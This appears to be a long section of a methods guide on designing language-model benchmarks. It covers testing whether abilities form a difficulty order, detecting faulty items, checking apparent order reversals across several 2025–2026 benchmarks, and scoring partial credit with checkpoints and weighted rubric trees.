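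The guessing rate may be above 25%, because models may rule out an airline that does not fly to Rome. The designer can measure the rate by disconnecting the search tool and giving the models item b again. This also directly tests whether b needs a. If it does, models that used to pass b should fall to the guessing rate once they cannot search. If they keep passing, they have another way to get the answer, and the designer should add it to the prerequisite or drop the claim that b needs a.

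Without such an experiment, the comparison can provide evidence that a is not a prerequisite for b, but it cannot establish that a is one. If none of the 25 models had passed b, that might be because b requires a, or just because b is much harder. And if nearly every model passes a, hardly any models that fail it are left to test.

### Testing items one at a time

A single pass or failure says little about one model on one item, because language models often give different answers when asked the same question again. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, avoid this problem by asking repeatedly. Their method, BSDProbe, checks for each item whether stronger models do at least as well as weaker ones:

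1. Rank six models by their accuracy on the whole benchmark.
2. Collect 20 responses from each model to each item and work out the share that are correct.
3. Find the closest sequence of success rates that never falls from a weaker model to a stronger one. Where the observed rates fall, the method averages neighbouring models until the fall disappears.
4. Calculate how much worse this sequence fits the data. The statistic is D = 2 × (log-likelihood of the observed rates − log-likelihood of the fitted rates), which is zero if the observed rates never fall.
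5. Compare D with simulated results from models whose success rates never fall. Flag the item if a value this large would occur in at most 5% of simulations, even under the simulated pattern most likely to produce it.

One flagged item, from the GSM8K set of school word problems, asks how many reports a man staples if he staples 30 every 15 minutes from 8:00 in the morning until 11:00 at night. From weakest to strongest, the six models had 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 of their 20 responses marked correct. The closest sequence that never falls is 23% for all six models, which gives a D of 81, a value no simulation reached. The answer key wrongly gave 360 reports, as if the man had stopped at 11:00 in the morning, while the three strongest models gave the correct answer, 1,800, every time.

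Hu and colleagues ran the test on six benchmarks with three sets of models: the Qwen3 family, the older Qwen2.5 family, and a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. The table shows the percentage of items flagged.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science, multiple choice | 56 | 48 | 58 |
| MMLU | many school and university subjects, multiple choice | 32 | 27 | 31 |
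| TriviaQA | facts, short answer | 25 | 26 | 37 |
| PopQA | facts, short answer | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 9 | 4 | 28 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The test allows false alarms on up to 5% of items, so the 4% flagged on MATH and GSM8K could all be false alarms. For the Qwen2.5 models, these two benchmarks look consistent with a single ranking. GPQA is clearly inconsistent with a single ranking, regardless of which models are evaluated.

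Guessing probably explains much of the high share of GPQA questions on which a weaker model appears to beat a stronger one, so this result does not show that half of the questions are faulty. GPQA questions have four options, and the three weakest Qwen2.5 models scored 25%, 25% and 29%, so their ranking is close to random. A model that does not know an answer may also pick the same option in nearly all 20 responses. On about a quarter of items that option will be correct, and the weak model will appear to beat a stronger one whose answers vary. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the 20 responses all reflect the same preference. Guessing cannot explain the 20% to 37% on the two short-answer tests of facts, where lucky guesses are rare. A likelier reason there is that facts have no natural order. A model can know the genre of a little-known film and not know who directed a famous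 one.

The ranking of the models is a weak point because Hu and colleagues estimate it from the same items they test and then treat it as certain. On MATH, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters ranks above the one with 32 billion by 0.02 percentage points, or one item out of 5,000. In the mixed set, four of the six models score between 92% and 95% on GSM8K, so there is little order among them to violate. The top Qwen3 models score almost as close together, but models from one family probably fail more of the same items.

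The test's decisions also depend on the number of responses per model. With five responses per model instead of 20, the test reached the same decision on 94% of MATH items but only 65% of GPQA items. Hu and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to inspect an item, and they list faulty questions, scoring errors and specialised models as possible causes. They describe six flagged items, one from each benchmark, that all had a fault in the question, the answer key or the processing. They chose these items as illustrations, so the examples can't be used to estimate what share of the other flagged items are faulty.

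### Whether models share one order of difficulty

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, appear to find the opposite. They want to shrink benchmarks to a small set of representative items, and part of their theory assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for all models. They tested this assumption on four benchmarks (MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and the commonsense tests WinoGrande and HellaSwag), with 20 models for each. They estimated the difficulty of every item and plotted each model's success rate from the easiest items to the hardest. In every plot, the rate started high, dropped around a certain difficulty and stayed low, and the drop came at a higher difficulty for stronger models. They concluded that a single order fits all 20 models reasonably well.

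Of these four benchmarks, BSDProbe covered only MMLU, where it flagged 27% to 32% of items. Huang and colleagues' curves for MMLU still look orderly. Both results can be true, because the curves average over many items of similar difficulty. Suppose 70% of items behave as the single order predicts, so that a model passes 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. The other 30% do not follow that order, and the model passes half of them at any difficulty. The averaged curve would still fall smoothly, from about 82% on easy items to about 19% on hard ones, so a reader could not tell from it that 30% of the items do not fit.

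BSDProbe tests whether stronger models pass a given item more often, while Huang and colleagues' plots show whether a given model passes easier items more often. These conditions are equivalent in a perfect Guttman scale, but in real data one can hold much better than the other. Huang and colleagues judged their plots by eye and drew none for GPQA, where BSDProbe found the most problems.

The evidence supports a shared order for large groups of items, as Kordi and colleagues also found with their ten bins, but gives much less support to a ranking of individual items. A designer can defend the claim that models generally do better at level 2 than at level 3 if each level contains many items. It is much riskier to infer that a model would pass a particular level-2 item because it passed one level-3 item.

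### Finding faulty items without deleting the evidence

Faulty items produce Guttman errors, so it helps to find them before drawing conclusions about order. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) propose a measure for this, the signed isotonic R², in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. It assumes that if all items measure the same ability, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other.

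For each pair of items, the method predicts the result on one from the result on the other as accurately as possible, with the constraint that a better result on the first never lowers the prediction for the second. R² is the share of the variation in the second item that this prediction explains. The method gives R² a plus sign if the two items rise together and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. An item's score is the average of these signed values over all its pairs, and the items with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. For the two travel items, whether a model passed a changes the predicted pass rate on b from 40% to 67%, which explains about 6% of the variation in b.

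Hardy and colleagues tested the measure on items that earlier reviewers had marked as faulty or sound. A randomly chosen faulty item looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 91% of the time for a set of high-school mathematics questions, 87% for GSM8K and 86% for five subjects from MMLU. Guessing would give 50%. In trials with random samples of 50 test-takers and 200 items, the measure had the best average rank of more than 100 statistics, well ahead of Loevinger's H. But its advantage over simpler tools was small, since the ordinary correlation between items scored 89%, 87% and 87% on the same three benchmarks.

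Even with a figure of 87%, most of the suspicious items can be sound, because the figure is not the share of those items that are faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, and the scores of faulty and sound items follow two bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who read the 100 most suspicious items would find about 28 faulty ones, far more than the five expected in a random selection of 100. But a program that deleted all 100 would also remove about 72 sound items.

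Those 72 would not be a random selection either, because a sound item looks suspicious when models pass and fail it in an unusual pattern, and order reversals create such patterns. In an example with three items and 100 models, 80 models pass item X, and 40 of these also pass the harder item Y. Sixty models pass item Z, which tests an ability unrelated to the other two, such as counting objects in a photograph.

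| Pair | Errors observed | Errors expected |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | 8 |
| X and Z | 12 | 12 |
| Z and Y | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 28 | 36 |

H for the three items is 1 − 28/36 = 0.22, which is too low for a scale. Deleting Z raises H to 1, a perfect order, but only because it removes the item that contradicted that order. Twelve of the models still count objects correctly while failing X, the easiest item.

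Questionnaire researchers routinely delete misfitting items. *The Patient Assessment of Chronic Illness Care*, a Mokken analysis of a questionnaire for patients, recommends improving the scale by removing items that break the expected pattern. That makes sense when the aim is to build a scale from whichever items will form one. A benchmark designer who wants to know *whether* abilities form an order cannot use the same procedure, because it keeps only the items that fit the expected pattern. Hardy and colleagues intend their scores to queue items for human review, and they warn that the method may flag too many items when a test measures several abilities.

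A designer should therefore delete an item only for a fault that a reviewer could find without seeing which models passed it, such as a wrong answer key or two identical options. Reporting H before and after the deletions shows how much of the order depends on them.

### Small samples and related models

The H of 0.33 for the two travel items came from 100 models, more than most designers can test, but its standard error is still about 0.14. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.05, which indicates almost no scale, to 0.62, which indicates a strong one. With 20 models in the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.3 to almost 1, too wide to be useful. *The Factor Structure of the Forms of Self-Criticising/Attacking & Self-Reassuring Scale*, a study of a psychological questionnaire, also notes that the standard errors can be large even in large samples and that Mokken's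 thresholds have to allow for this.

A benchmark with 200 items has 19,900 pairs of items, so testing every pair at a 5% false-alarm rate could produce almost 1,000 false alarms. When only a few models are available, it is better to test a few claims chosen in advance and to compare whole levels with many items each.

These calculations assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence, which is often untrue. Developers release one model in several sizes, and others adapt those. Huang and colleagues point out that public leaderboards can include many of these adaptations. If 100 models were 20 sets of five near-identical copies, the uncertainty would be that of 20 models. The simplest remedy is to keep one model from each family. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, so that models from the same family enter or leave the sample together.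 Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark (2021) adapt Mokken's method to data in which the test-takers come in groups, in *A two-step, test-guided Mokken scale analysis, for nonclustered and clustered data*.

Related items can make H too high. If a benchmark contains several rewordings of one question, models will tend to pass or fail them all together, which produces few Guttman errors. *Violations of local stochastic independence exaggerate scalability in Mokken scaling analysis* reports this effect in a study of a health questionnaire. The designer should remove all but one version of each question before calculating H.

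Related models can also make an order look more general than it is, because they learn from similar data and fail on similar items. BSDProbe flagged 4% of GSM8K items when it used only Qwen2.5 models and 28% when it used models from several developers. A designer who had tested only Qwen2.5 would have found a nearly perfect order and had no reason to doubt it held for other models.

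## Deciding whether an out-of-order result is real

A system can produce order reversals even when it is more accurate on the task expected to be easier. Suppose it counts the objects in a photograph correctly 80% of the time and solves school word problems 30% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will fail the counting question and solve the word problem in 6% of pairs (0.2 × 0.3). A benchmark with 1,000 such pairs would show about 60 reversals.

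A reversal counts against the designer's order only if the system does better on the higher task than on the lower one over repeated attempts. The difference must also come from the abilities the designer named, not from how the designer worded, presented or scored the questions. Published studies usually provide good evidence that the difference is repeatable but leave more doubt about its cause.

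### CoreCognition

CoreCognition, the benchmark that arranges 12 abilities by stages of child development, produced some reversals of that order. Li and colleagues gave its 1,503 questions about images and videos to 230 models, and also tested people. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results, in percent.

| Ability | When children acquire it | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | infancy | 86 | 87 |
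| Object permanence (hidden objects still exist) | infancy | 88 | 53 |
| Perspective-taking (seeing what others see) | from about age 7 | 92 | 43 |
| Understanding intentions | from about age 11 | 82 | 85 |
| Tool use | from about age 11 | 92 | 97 |

Li and colleagues write that people's ability to understand intentions largely depends on taking others' perspectives. GPT-4o did slightly better than people on understanding intentions but less than half as well as they did on perspective-taking. It also matched people on object boundaries, one of the earliest abilities to develop, so its weaknesses do not simply follow the stages of human development.

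A question that tests an infant ability may still be too hard for an infant. Li and colleagues deliberately made their questions harder than psychologists' experiments on children. In one type of permanence question, the model watches a video of someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling them, then has to find the ball. A model that loses track of the cup will fail, whether or not it treats the hidden ball as still existing. The human score of 88% shows that adults can answer these questions, but not that the models fail because they lack permanence.

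Guessing makes it harder to compare abilities, because some questions have two options and others have four. Li and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each accuracy by the accuracy that guessing would give. This favours questions with more options: a perfect score becomes 4 on four-option questions but only 2 on two-option ones. The usual correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The two methods can rank the same pair of results differently.

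| | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy divided by chance | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Usual correction | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The uncorrected accuracies that Li and colleagues report also rise from the early abilities to the late ones, so their correction did not create the whole pattern, though it may have exaggerated it.

Some of the failures on perspective-taking may have come from models misunderstanding the question. Of the 30 models whose scores Li and colleagues list, 12 scored between 25% and 31%, about what guessing would give with four options. But scores on this ability fell as models got bigger, which suggests that the bigger models were choosing a particular wrong answer rather than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to an egocentric bias, a tendency to answer from one's own viewpoint. A model would give the same answers if it misread the question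 as being about the camera's view. Adding a short description of the tested ability to the prompt raised average accuracy across the benchmark by more than 6%, while most other changes to the prompt did not help.

Seven of the 30 listed models reverse GPT-4o's pattern. They scored 55% to 83% on perspective-taking but only 24% to 35% on intentions, where the other 23 all scored above 50%. The seven come from several developers. The gap between the two groups could be a real difference in ability, but a change in how the researchers ran or scored some of the models would look much the same. A designer who saw such a gap should read the raw answers before interpreting it.

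Noise may explain some of the weak correlations between early and later abilities that Li and colleagues read as missing scaffolding. It lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. If half the variation on each of two tests is noise, a true correlation of 0.7 between them appears as 0.35, which is below the 0.4 that Li and colleagues treat as modest. The choice of models also affects correlations. They rose slightly when Li and colleagues included more of the weaker models, probably because weak models fail at nearly everything.

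GPT-4o's own scores are more informative than the correlations. If the questions measure what they are supposed to, a model can pass the intentions questions without being good at perspective-taking. But it may pass them in a different way from people, or by using a shortcut.

### Concept hacking

Li and colleagues tested for shortcuts using what they call *concept hacking*. They altered the pictures for 45 questions so that each question had the opposite answer. For example, one question asks whether a bridge running out to sea gets narrower. In the original picture it doesn't, though the far end looks narrower because it is further away. In the altered picture, the bridge really does taper. The table gives Li and colleagues' interpretation of each combination of answers.

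| Original picture | Altered picture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | the model has the ability |
| right | wrong | the model used a shortcut |
| wrong | right or wrong | the model lacks the ability |

A model that always answered "the width stays the same" would score 100% on a benchmark made up only of originals but fail every altered version. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake, explaining that converging lines created an illusion of narrowing even when the bridge really narrowed. Several large, high-scoring models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than guessing on the altered versions. Other models did the opposite. Most models were better than guessing on both, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on both.

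A single pair is too little evidence for the interpretation in the table. On two-option questions, a model that guesses gets both pictures right a quarter of the time. A model that has the ability can also get the original wrong because it misread the picture or the question.

The experiment has 45 pairs across 12 abilities, which is fewer than four per ability on average. Even across all 45 pairs, if a model got both pictures right in half of them, the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 65%. The experiment is good evidence that shortcuts are common, but it can't show which abilities they affect most. To confirm a reversal, the designer needs altered versions of the higher questions in particular, because the surprising success would disappear on them if it came from a shortcut. If a model scored 97% on tool use but only 40% on altered versions of the same questions, its low score on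 perspective-taking would no longer be out of order.

### Visual tasks for children

Two benchmarks published in January 2026 tested newer models on visual tasks that children can do, such as tracing a line through a tangle or finding the odd one out. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from developmental tests and textbooks for children under 12. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 50 questions for each of ten tasks.

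| | BabyVision | KidVis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 388 | 500 |
| Best model | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% | GPT-5, 67.3% |
| Second-best model | GPT-5.2, 34.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65.5% |
| Human comparison | 16 adults, 94.1% | 3 children aged 6 to 7, 95.3% |

Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Its result on BabyVision looks like a large reversal. It scored 44 points below the adults, a gap too large to come from the choice of adults.

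The comparison with children is much weaker. Chen and colleagues tested 20 children in each of four age groups, but on only 20 of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average three-year-old and about 20 percentage points, or four questions, worse than the average six-year-old. KidVis compares models with only three children, enough to show that children that age can do the tasks, but not how well they usually do. Some of BabyVision's tasks are also not very basic. One is to pick the cube that a flat pattern folds into, and the adults, all university graduates, got only 78% of these questions right.

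Chen and colleagues think models fail because they turn pictures into words before reasoning about them, and words cannot describe the exact curve of a line. If the only problem were having to answer in words, models that draw their answers should do much better. On 280 adapted questions, the best of three image generators scored 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. These results don't support the idea that models have the ability but can't show it in words. However, the comparison is imperfect because the image generators were different models from those that answered in words, and they were scored by different rules.

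Lack of practice is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar questions. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on the tracking tasks fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

The models also differed much more than the averages suggest. On one line-tracing task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%, GPT-5.2 scored 56%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 scored zero, so that failure is not a general limit of AI systems. Smaller differences can be noise. On a task with rotated patterns, GPT-5.2 averaged 65% and Gemini 3 Pro 55%, but each model's score had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs.

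The categories in KidVis have a problem because they overlap. Each task draws on two of six visual capabilities, and Wang and colleagues score each capability by averaging its tasks. Concentration and tracking share two of their three tasks. GPT-5 scored 58% on concentration and 48% on tracking, but if the tasks count equally, the whole difference comes from counting objects in a cluttered scene and finding a shape hidden among lines, the two tasks they don't share.

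Wang and colleagues also found models answering according to what is typical rather than what the image shows. For example, a model shown an animal with an extra leg may report the usual number. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake with the bridge, but here it causes a failure on a supposedly basic task. A model that counts legs correctly on ordinary animals but not on unusual ones may still be able to count.

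The newest models in these two studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. The scores show a large gap at that time, but not whether it has since closed. The smaller gap on KidVis doesn't mean the gap was closing, because KidVis used different questions and tested older models. Anyone claiming a reversal in a current model should rerun the questions on that model.

### Reversals between Bloom's levels

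Two studies found that models did better at some of the higher levels of Bloom's taxonomy than at lower ones. Research on students never established that the levels form a strict hierarchy, so these results conflict with the taxonomy but not necessarily with how people perform.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, describe BloomQA, a method that turns professional guidelines into multiple-choice questions. (This is a different team from BabyVision's.) A language model writes a short scenario in which somebody neglects a recommended practice. A teacher might never quiz the students, for example, so they soon forget the material. The scenario then becomes four questions:

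- *Remember* asks which practice the teacher neglected, and the options name practices.
- *Understand* asks which practice explains the problem, and the options are causes and effects.
- *Apply* asks which practice would help next time, and the options are future actions.
- *Analyze* asks which practice fits the scenario best, and the options list advantages and drawbacks.

The scenario and the correct practice stay the same, and only the question and the wording of the options change. Each model answered 600 scenarios at all four levels in each field. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, in percent.

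| Field | Guessing | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 20 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 59.5 | 90.4 |
| Dietetics | 25 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Caregiving | 20 | 60.4 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 82.5 |

In teaching, DeepSeek-V3 scores 20.5 points higher on Analyze than on Remember. Because both levels use the same 600 scenarios, it must have passed Analyze and failed Remember on at least 123 of them. Run-to-run noise is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

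But the labels "Remember" and "Analyze" may not describe what the questions require. Even the Remember question takes more than recall, because the model has to work out from a story what went wrong. The Analyze options give more information about each practice, and some of it may match details in the scenario. A longer option can therefore make a question easier even though it is labeled as harder. The longer options do not help everywhere, as the results in dietetics show, but they could still explain the result in teaching. To test this, researchers could give the Remember question the longer options and see whether scores rise.

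The 600 scenarios also come from only 36 teaching practices, so they are not 600 independent pieces of evidence. If the Analyze wording happened to suit ten of those practices particularly well, it would help on a large share of the questions.

In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found instead that average scores rose and fell as Bloom's levels got higher. They tested 25 models, most of them small and free to download, on UPBench, which has 405 urban planning questions at five of the levels, in Chinese and American versions. The format of the questions also changed with the level.

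| Level | Average score | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 89.6% | choose one correct statement |
| Understand | 55.3% | choose all the correct statements |
| Apply | 76.2% | solve a planning problem |
| Analyze | 81.8% | judge whether a claim is true |
| Evaluate | 37.9% | supply the term for something described |

The question format may explain some of the dip at Understand, from which Deng and colleagues conclude that models struggle to understand how concepts are related. Choosing all the correct statements is harder than judging one of them. If a question has four statements, an answer counts only when all four judgments are right, and a model judges each one correctly 86% of the time, its score will be 0.86⁴, or about 55%. That matches the average at Understand, even though the model's accuracy on single statements is slightly above the Analyze average of 82%.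 The format would explain less of the dip if the scoring gave credit for partly correct sets.

Guessing also affects the levels differently. A guess on a true-or-false question has a 50% chance of being right, so the usual correction for guessing lowers the Analyze score from 82% to 64%. A question that asks for a term can rarely be answered by guessing, but it mainly tests recall, so the low Evaluate score is doubtful evidence about the ability to evaluate.

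Deng and colleagues report that the dip remained after they adjusted for experts' difficulty ratings. Format could still explain the dip, because each level has its own format and adjusting for difficulty can't separate the effect of level from that of format. Scoring also differed between levels, with an AI judge scoring the three lower ones and a panel of experts scoring the two upper ones. On a sample of 60 questions, the judge's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.67. To separate level from format, a designer could write both true-or-false and choose-all questions for Understand and Analyze, using the same scoring rule at both levels.

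One model's results also suggest a fault in processing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.5% at Remember in the American version but 40.7% in the Chinese one. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, scored 65.4% on the same Chinese questions. Some of Gemini's answers may have been in a form that the scoring program could not read, although Deng and colleagues attribute such differences to training data.

A designer can avoid rewriting questions by assigning levels to existing ones. In *STEMVerse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o assign Bloom's levels to 20,374 science and mathematics problems, and specialists checked a tenth of the labels. The specialists largely agreed with each other, but their agreement doesn't show that one level is harder than another. The problems range from school word problems to olympiad questions, so the designer would still have to check whether topic, format and guessing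 rate vary with the level.

### Evidence for a fixed order, and how early failures can create it

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, found what looks like an orderly progression. Their company, Surge AI, built a simulated online shop for computer parts, and models acted as customer-support staff on 150 tasks. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61%. From the failures, Ritchie and colleagues identified five levels:

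1. using tools, such as searching for a customer with the right settings
2. planning a series of steps
3. adapting when a step does not work
4. staying grounded in the facts of the task
5. common sense

Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two. Nova 1 Pro, for example, had to find gold or platinum customers with high-priority support tickets. It searched the tickets for a customer whose ID was "gold" instead of searching the customer records by status. GPT-5 used the tools well, but when a customer identified themselves by writing that the name under their account "should be set to Sarah Kim", it tried to change the name.

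This pattern can appear even if the weaker and stronger models have the same common sense, because a model that fails early never reaches the later step. Suppose each task requires a search and then a common-sense judgment. The weak model searches correctly 40% of the time and the strong one 95%, and after a correct search, both make the right judgment 60% of the time.

| Out of 100 tasks | Weak model | Strong model |
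|---|---|---|
| Fails at the search | 60 | 5 |
| Reaches the judgment | 40 | 95 |
| Fails at the judgment | 16 | 38 |
| Completes the task | 24 | 57 |

Common sense accounts for 21% of the weak model's failures (16 of 76) and 88% of the strong model's (38 of 43). But both models fail 40% of the common-sense judgments they reach. Even if the weak model had better common sense than the strong one, most of its failures would still have come from searches. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models rarely got far enough for common sense to be the main obstacle. They left counting the failures at each level for later work.

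A fairer comparison would count only the tasks in which a model reached the later step. Even this comparison can mislead if the weak model reaches that step mostly on easy tasks. It is better to give both models the correct search results and test their judgment directly.

The categories can also overlap. Several models searched for products by "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database listed "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did not sell them. Ritchie and colleagues count this as a failure to adapt, but a reviewer could reasonably call it a lack of common sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once invented a customer's email address but recovered when the search failed, so a level-3 ability made up for a level-4 mistake. Ritchie and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a tool for diagnosis and say that the abilities overlap and can develop in parallel.

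The study does support treating tool use as a prerequisite. In this shop, a model can get the information only through tools, so a model that can't use them will fail almost everything else. For the higher levels, the evidence shows what stopped each model first, but does not show that the abilities have an order.

### Correct definitions without understanding

An ordinary-looking pattern of results can mislead too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, write and edit examples of them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but then often misused them. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

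The researchers measured how often models failed to use a concept they had just defined, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as guessing. The rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. When there are two possible answers, a rate of 0.55 means about 28% of the answers were wrong, not 55%.

This result fits the expected order, because Bloom's taxonomy places defining a concept below applying it. But a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a pupil. Teachers can test a pupil with a few well-chosen questions because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways, and a pupil who avoids the usual mistakes has probably understood. A model can make mistakes that no pupil would make. People can also recite definitions they don't understand, so a designer would need human results on the same tasks to know how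 large the difference is.

An order reversal requires checking the passes and failures at both levels. A system that passes "apply" and fails "define" might have misunderstood the request for a definition, or it might have passed the application task without understanding the concept.

### A checklist for surprising results

The seven checks below start with faults in the questions and end with the system itself, because collecting 20 answers to a faulty question is no more useful than collecting one. If the reversal disappears at any step, the designer has found something to repair in the benchmark. A reversal that remains after all seven checks is evidence against the assumed order.

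1. **Answer key.** Ask two people who have not seen the results to answer both questions and explain their answers. Start with any question on which models do worse than guessing. In BloomQA, the questions about five of the 55 dietary practices had this problem. Removing problem questions like these changed the models' estimated accuracy by up to 6.2 points, about as much as the gap between DeepSeek-V3's scores for Remember and Analyze in dietetics.

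2. **Guessing rate.** Work out the chance of a lucky pass on each question and apply the usual correction. Then measure the rate by removing the picture, scenario or tool that the system should need. Chen and colleagues, in their discussion of earlier benchmarks for BabyVision, cite a result of 42.9% on MMMU without any images, so the real rate can be far above the theoretical one.

3. **Wording.** Write each question in at least three ways that leave the answer unchanged. A question about perspective should say whose left and right it means. Check whether the correct option is longer, more detailed or closer to the wording of the scenario than the others.

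4. **Input and answer format.** Use the same answer format and scoring rule at both levels. If the system fails a question about a picture, replace the picture with an accurate description and ask again. A system that can then say how many objects there are in total can add, and its problem is with seeing them. Read the raw answers as well, to make sure that the scoring program did not reject correct ones.

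5. **Prompting.** Give the system the same instructions, tools and time to reason on both questions. Then add a sentence explaining what the question is about, as Li and colleagues did for CoreCognition. If the system now passes the lower question, report both results: it can do the task with an explanation but not without one.

6. **Shortcut controls.** Change the detail that determines the answer and leave everything else alone, as in the picture of the tapering bridge. Do this for the higher question first, because its pass is the surprising part. Then do it for the lower one, in case the system failed by relying on what is usually true.

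7. **Repeat runs.** Collect about 20 answers to each question. If the system passes the higher question 18 times and the lower one 6 times, the difference is 60 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 84. If the results are 13 and 9, the difference could easily be chance. Repeated answers show only how reliably the system handles those two questions, so test the same abilities with new questions too. The most striking reversal among hundreds of pairs will usually look smaller the second time, because luck helped to make it the most striking.

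## Giving partial credit with checkpoints and rubrics

Many benchmarks now use whole jobs as items, such as repairing a program or booking a trip. In an *end-to-end task*, a system passes only if it finishes the whole job without help on its parts. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, describe three runs at the same sales-analysis task, all of which failed the official test. Judged against a checklist of nine requirements, the runs had met three, five and nine of them. (The log of the third run supported all nine, but the official test rejected the file it saved.)

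A designer gives partial credit by splitting a task into *checkpoints*, intermediate results that each pass or fail, and choosing a rule for combining them into a score. The rule can matter as much as the checkpoints, because the same run may score 0 under one rule and 0.75 under another.

### Splitting a task

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The team wrote a *rubric tree* for each paper, which starts with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and repeatedly splits it into narrower ones. Meeting all the narrower requirements means meeting the one above. The team kept splitting until an expert could check a requirement in less than 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements at the ends of the branches and took several weeks per paper, with help from one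 of the paper's original authors.

There are three types of requirement: the agent has written the code for a step, the code has run, and the results match the paper's. Matching results would be enough to show that an agent had replicated a paper, but grading only on results would give no credit to an agent that had written most of the code. Correct code would also be enough in principle, but nobody can reliably tell whether code is correct without running it.

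### Five rules for combining checkpoints

Suppose a travel assistant has to book a flight, and the designer sets four checkpoints in this order:

- C1: choose the right flight
- C2: pay for it
- N1: email the itinerary to the traveller
- N2: add the flight to the traveller's calendar

C1 and C2 are *critical*, meaning the job fails without them. N1 and N2 are ordinary. In Run 1, the agent does everything except the calendar entry. In Run 2, it never pays but still emails the itinerary and fills in the calendar.

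| Rule | Score | Run 1 (misses N2) | Run 2 (misses C2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum | share of checkpoints passed | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Stopping at the first miss | share passed before the first failure | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gate-then-average | 0 if a critical checkpoint fails, otherwise the average of the ordinary ones | 0.5 | 0 |

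The plain sum treats a missing ticket as no worse than a missing calendar entry. Run 2 may even be worse than doing nothing, because the traveller could turn up at the airport without a ticket. All-or-nothing scoring gives run 2 zero, but it also gives zero to run 1, which bought the ticket.

Stopping at the first miss makes sense when later checkpoints are worthless without the earlier ones. But the score then depends on the order in which the designer lists the checkpoints. If the calendar entry came first, run 1's score would drop from 0.75 to 0. This rule takes the order for granted, but a designer can use statistical models of ordered steps to test whether it holds.

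The fifth rule is the weighted rubric tree, which Starace and colleagues use. Each requirement has a weight *w*, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores *s*:

parent = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The calculation starts at the ends of the branches and works up to the top. The result for the two travel runs depends on the weights. Weighting payment heavily would lower run 2's score, but the score would fall below 0.1 only if payment had more than 90% of the total weight, and the other three checkpoints would then hardly matter.

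A tree also prevents arbitrary choices about how finely to split a step from changing that step's weight. Suppose the designer replaces "pay for it" with five checkpoints, one for each field of the payment form. In a plain sum, payment then accounts for five of the eight points, though it is no more important than before. In a tree, the five new checkpoints share payment's old weight.

Starace and colleagues set weights by importance, not by difficulty. Giving more weight to whatever people find harder would build the human difficulty order into the score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, uses weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1 for four levels of importance, so one failure at the top level outweighs five at the third. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday errands that last for weeks, gives its largest weights to safety so that an agent can't offset a privacy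 leak with many routine successes. However, failing a heavily weighted check can still leave a high score. If one check had a weight of 12 and 57 others had a weight of 1, a run that failed only the heavy one would still score 83%.

### Gates, penalties and caps

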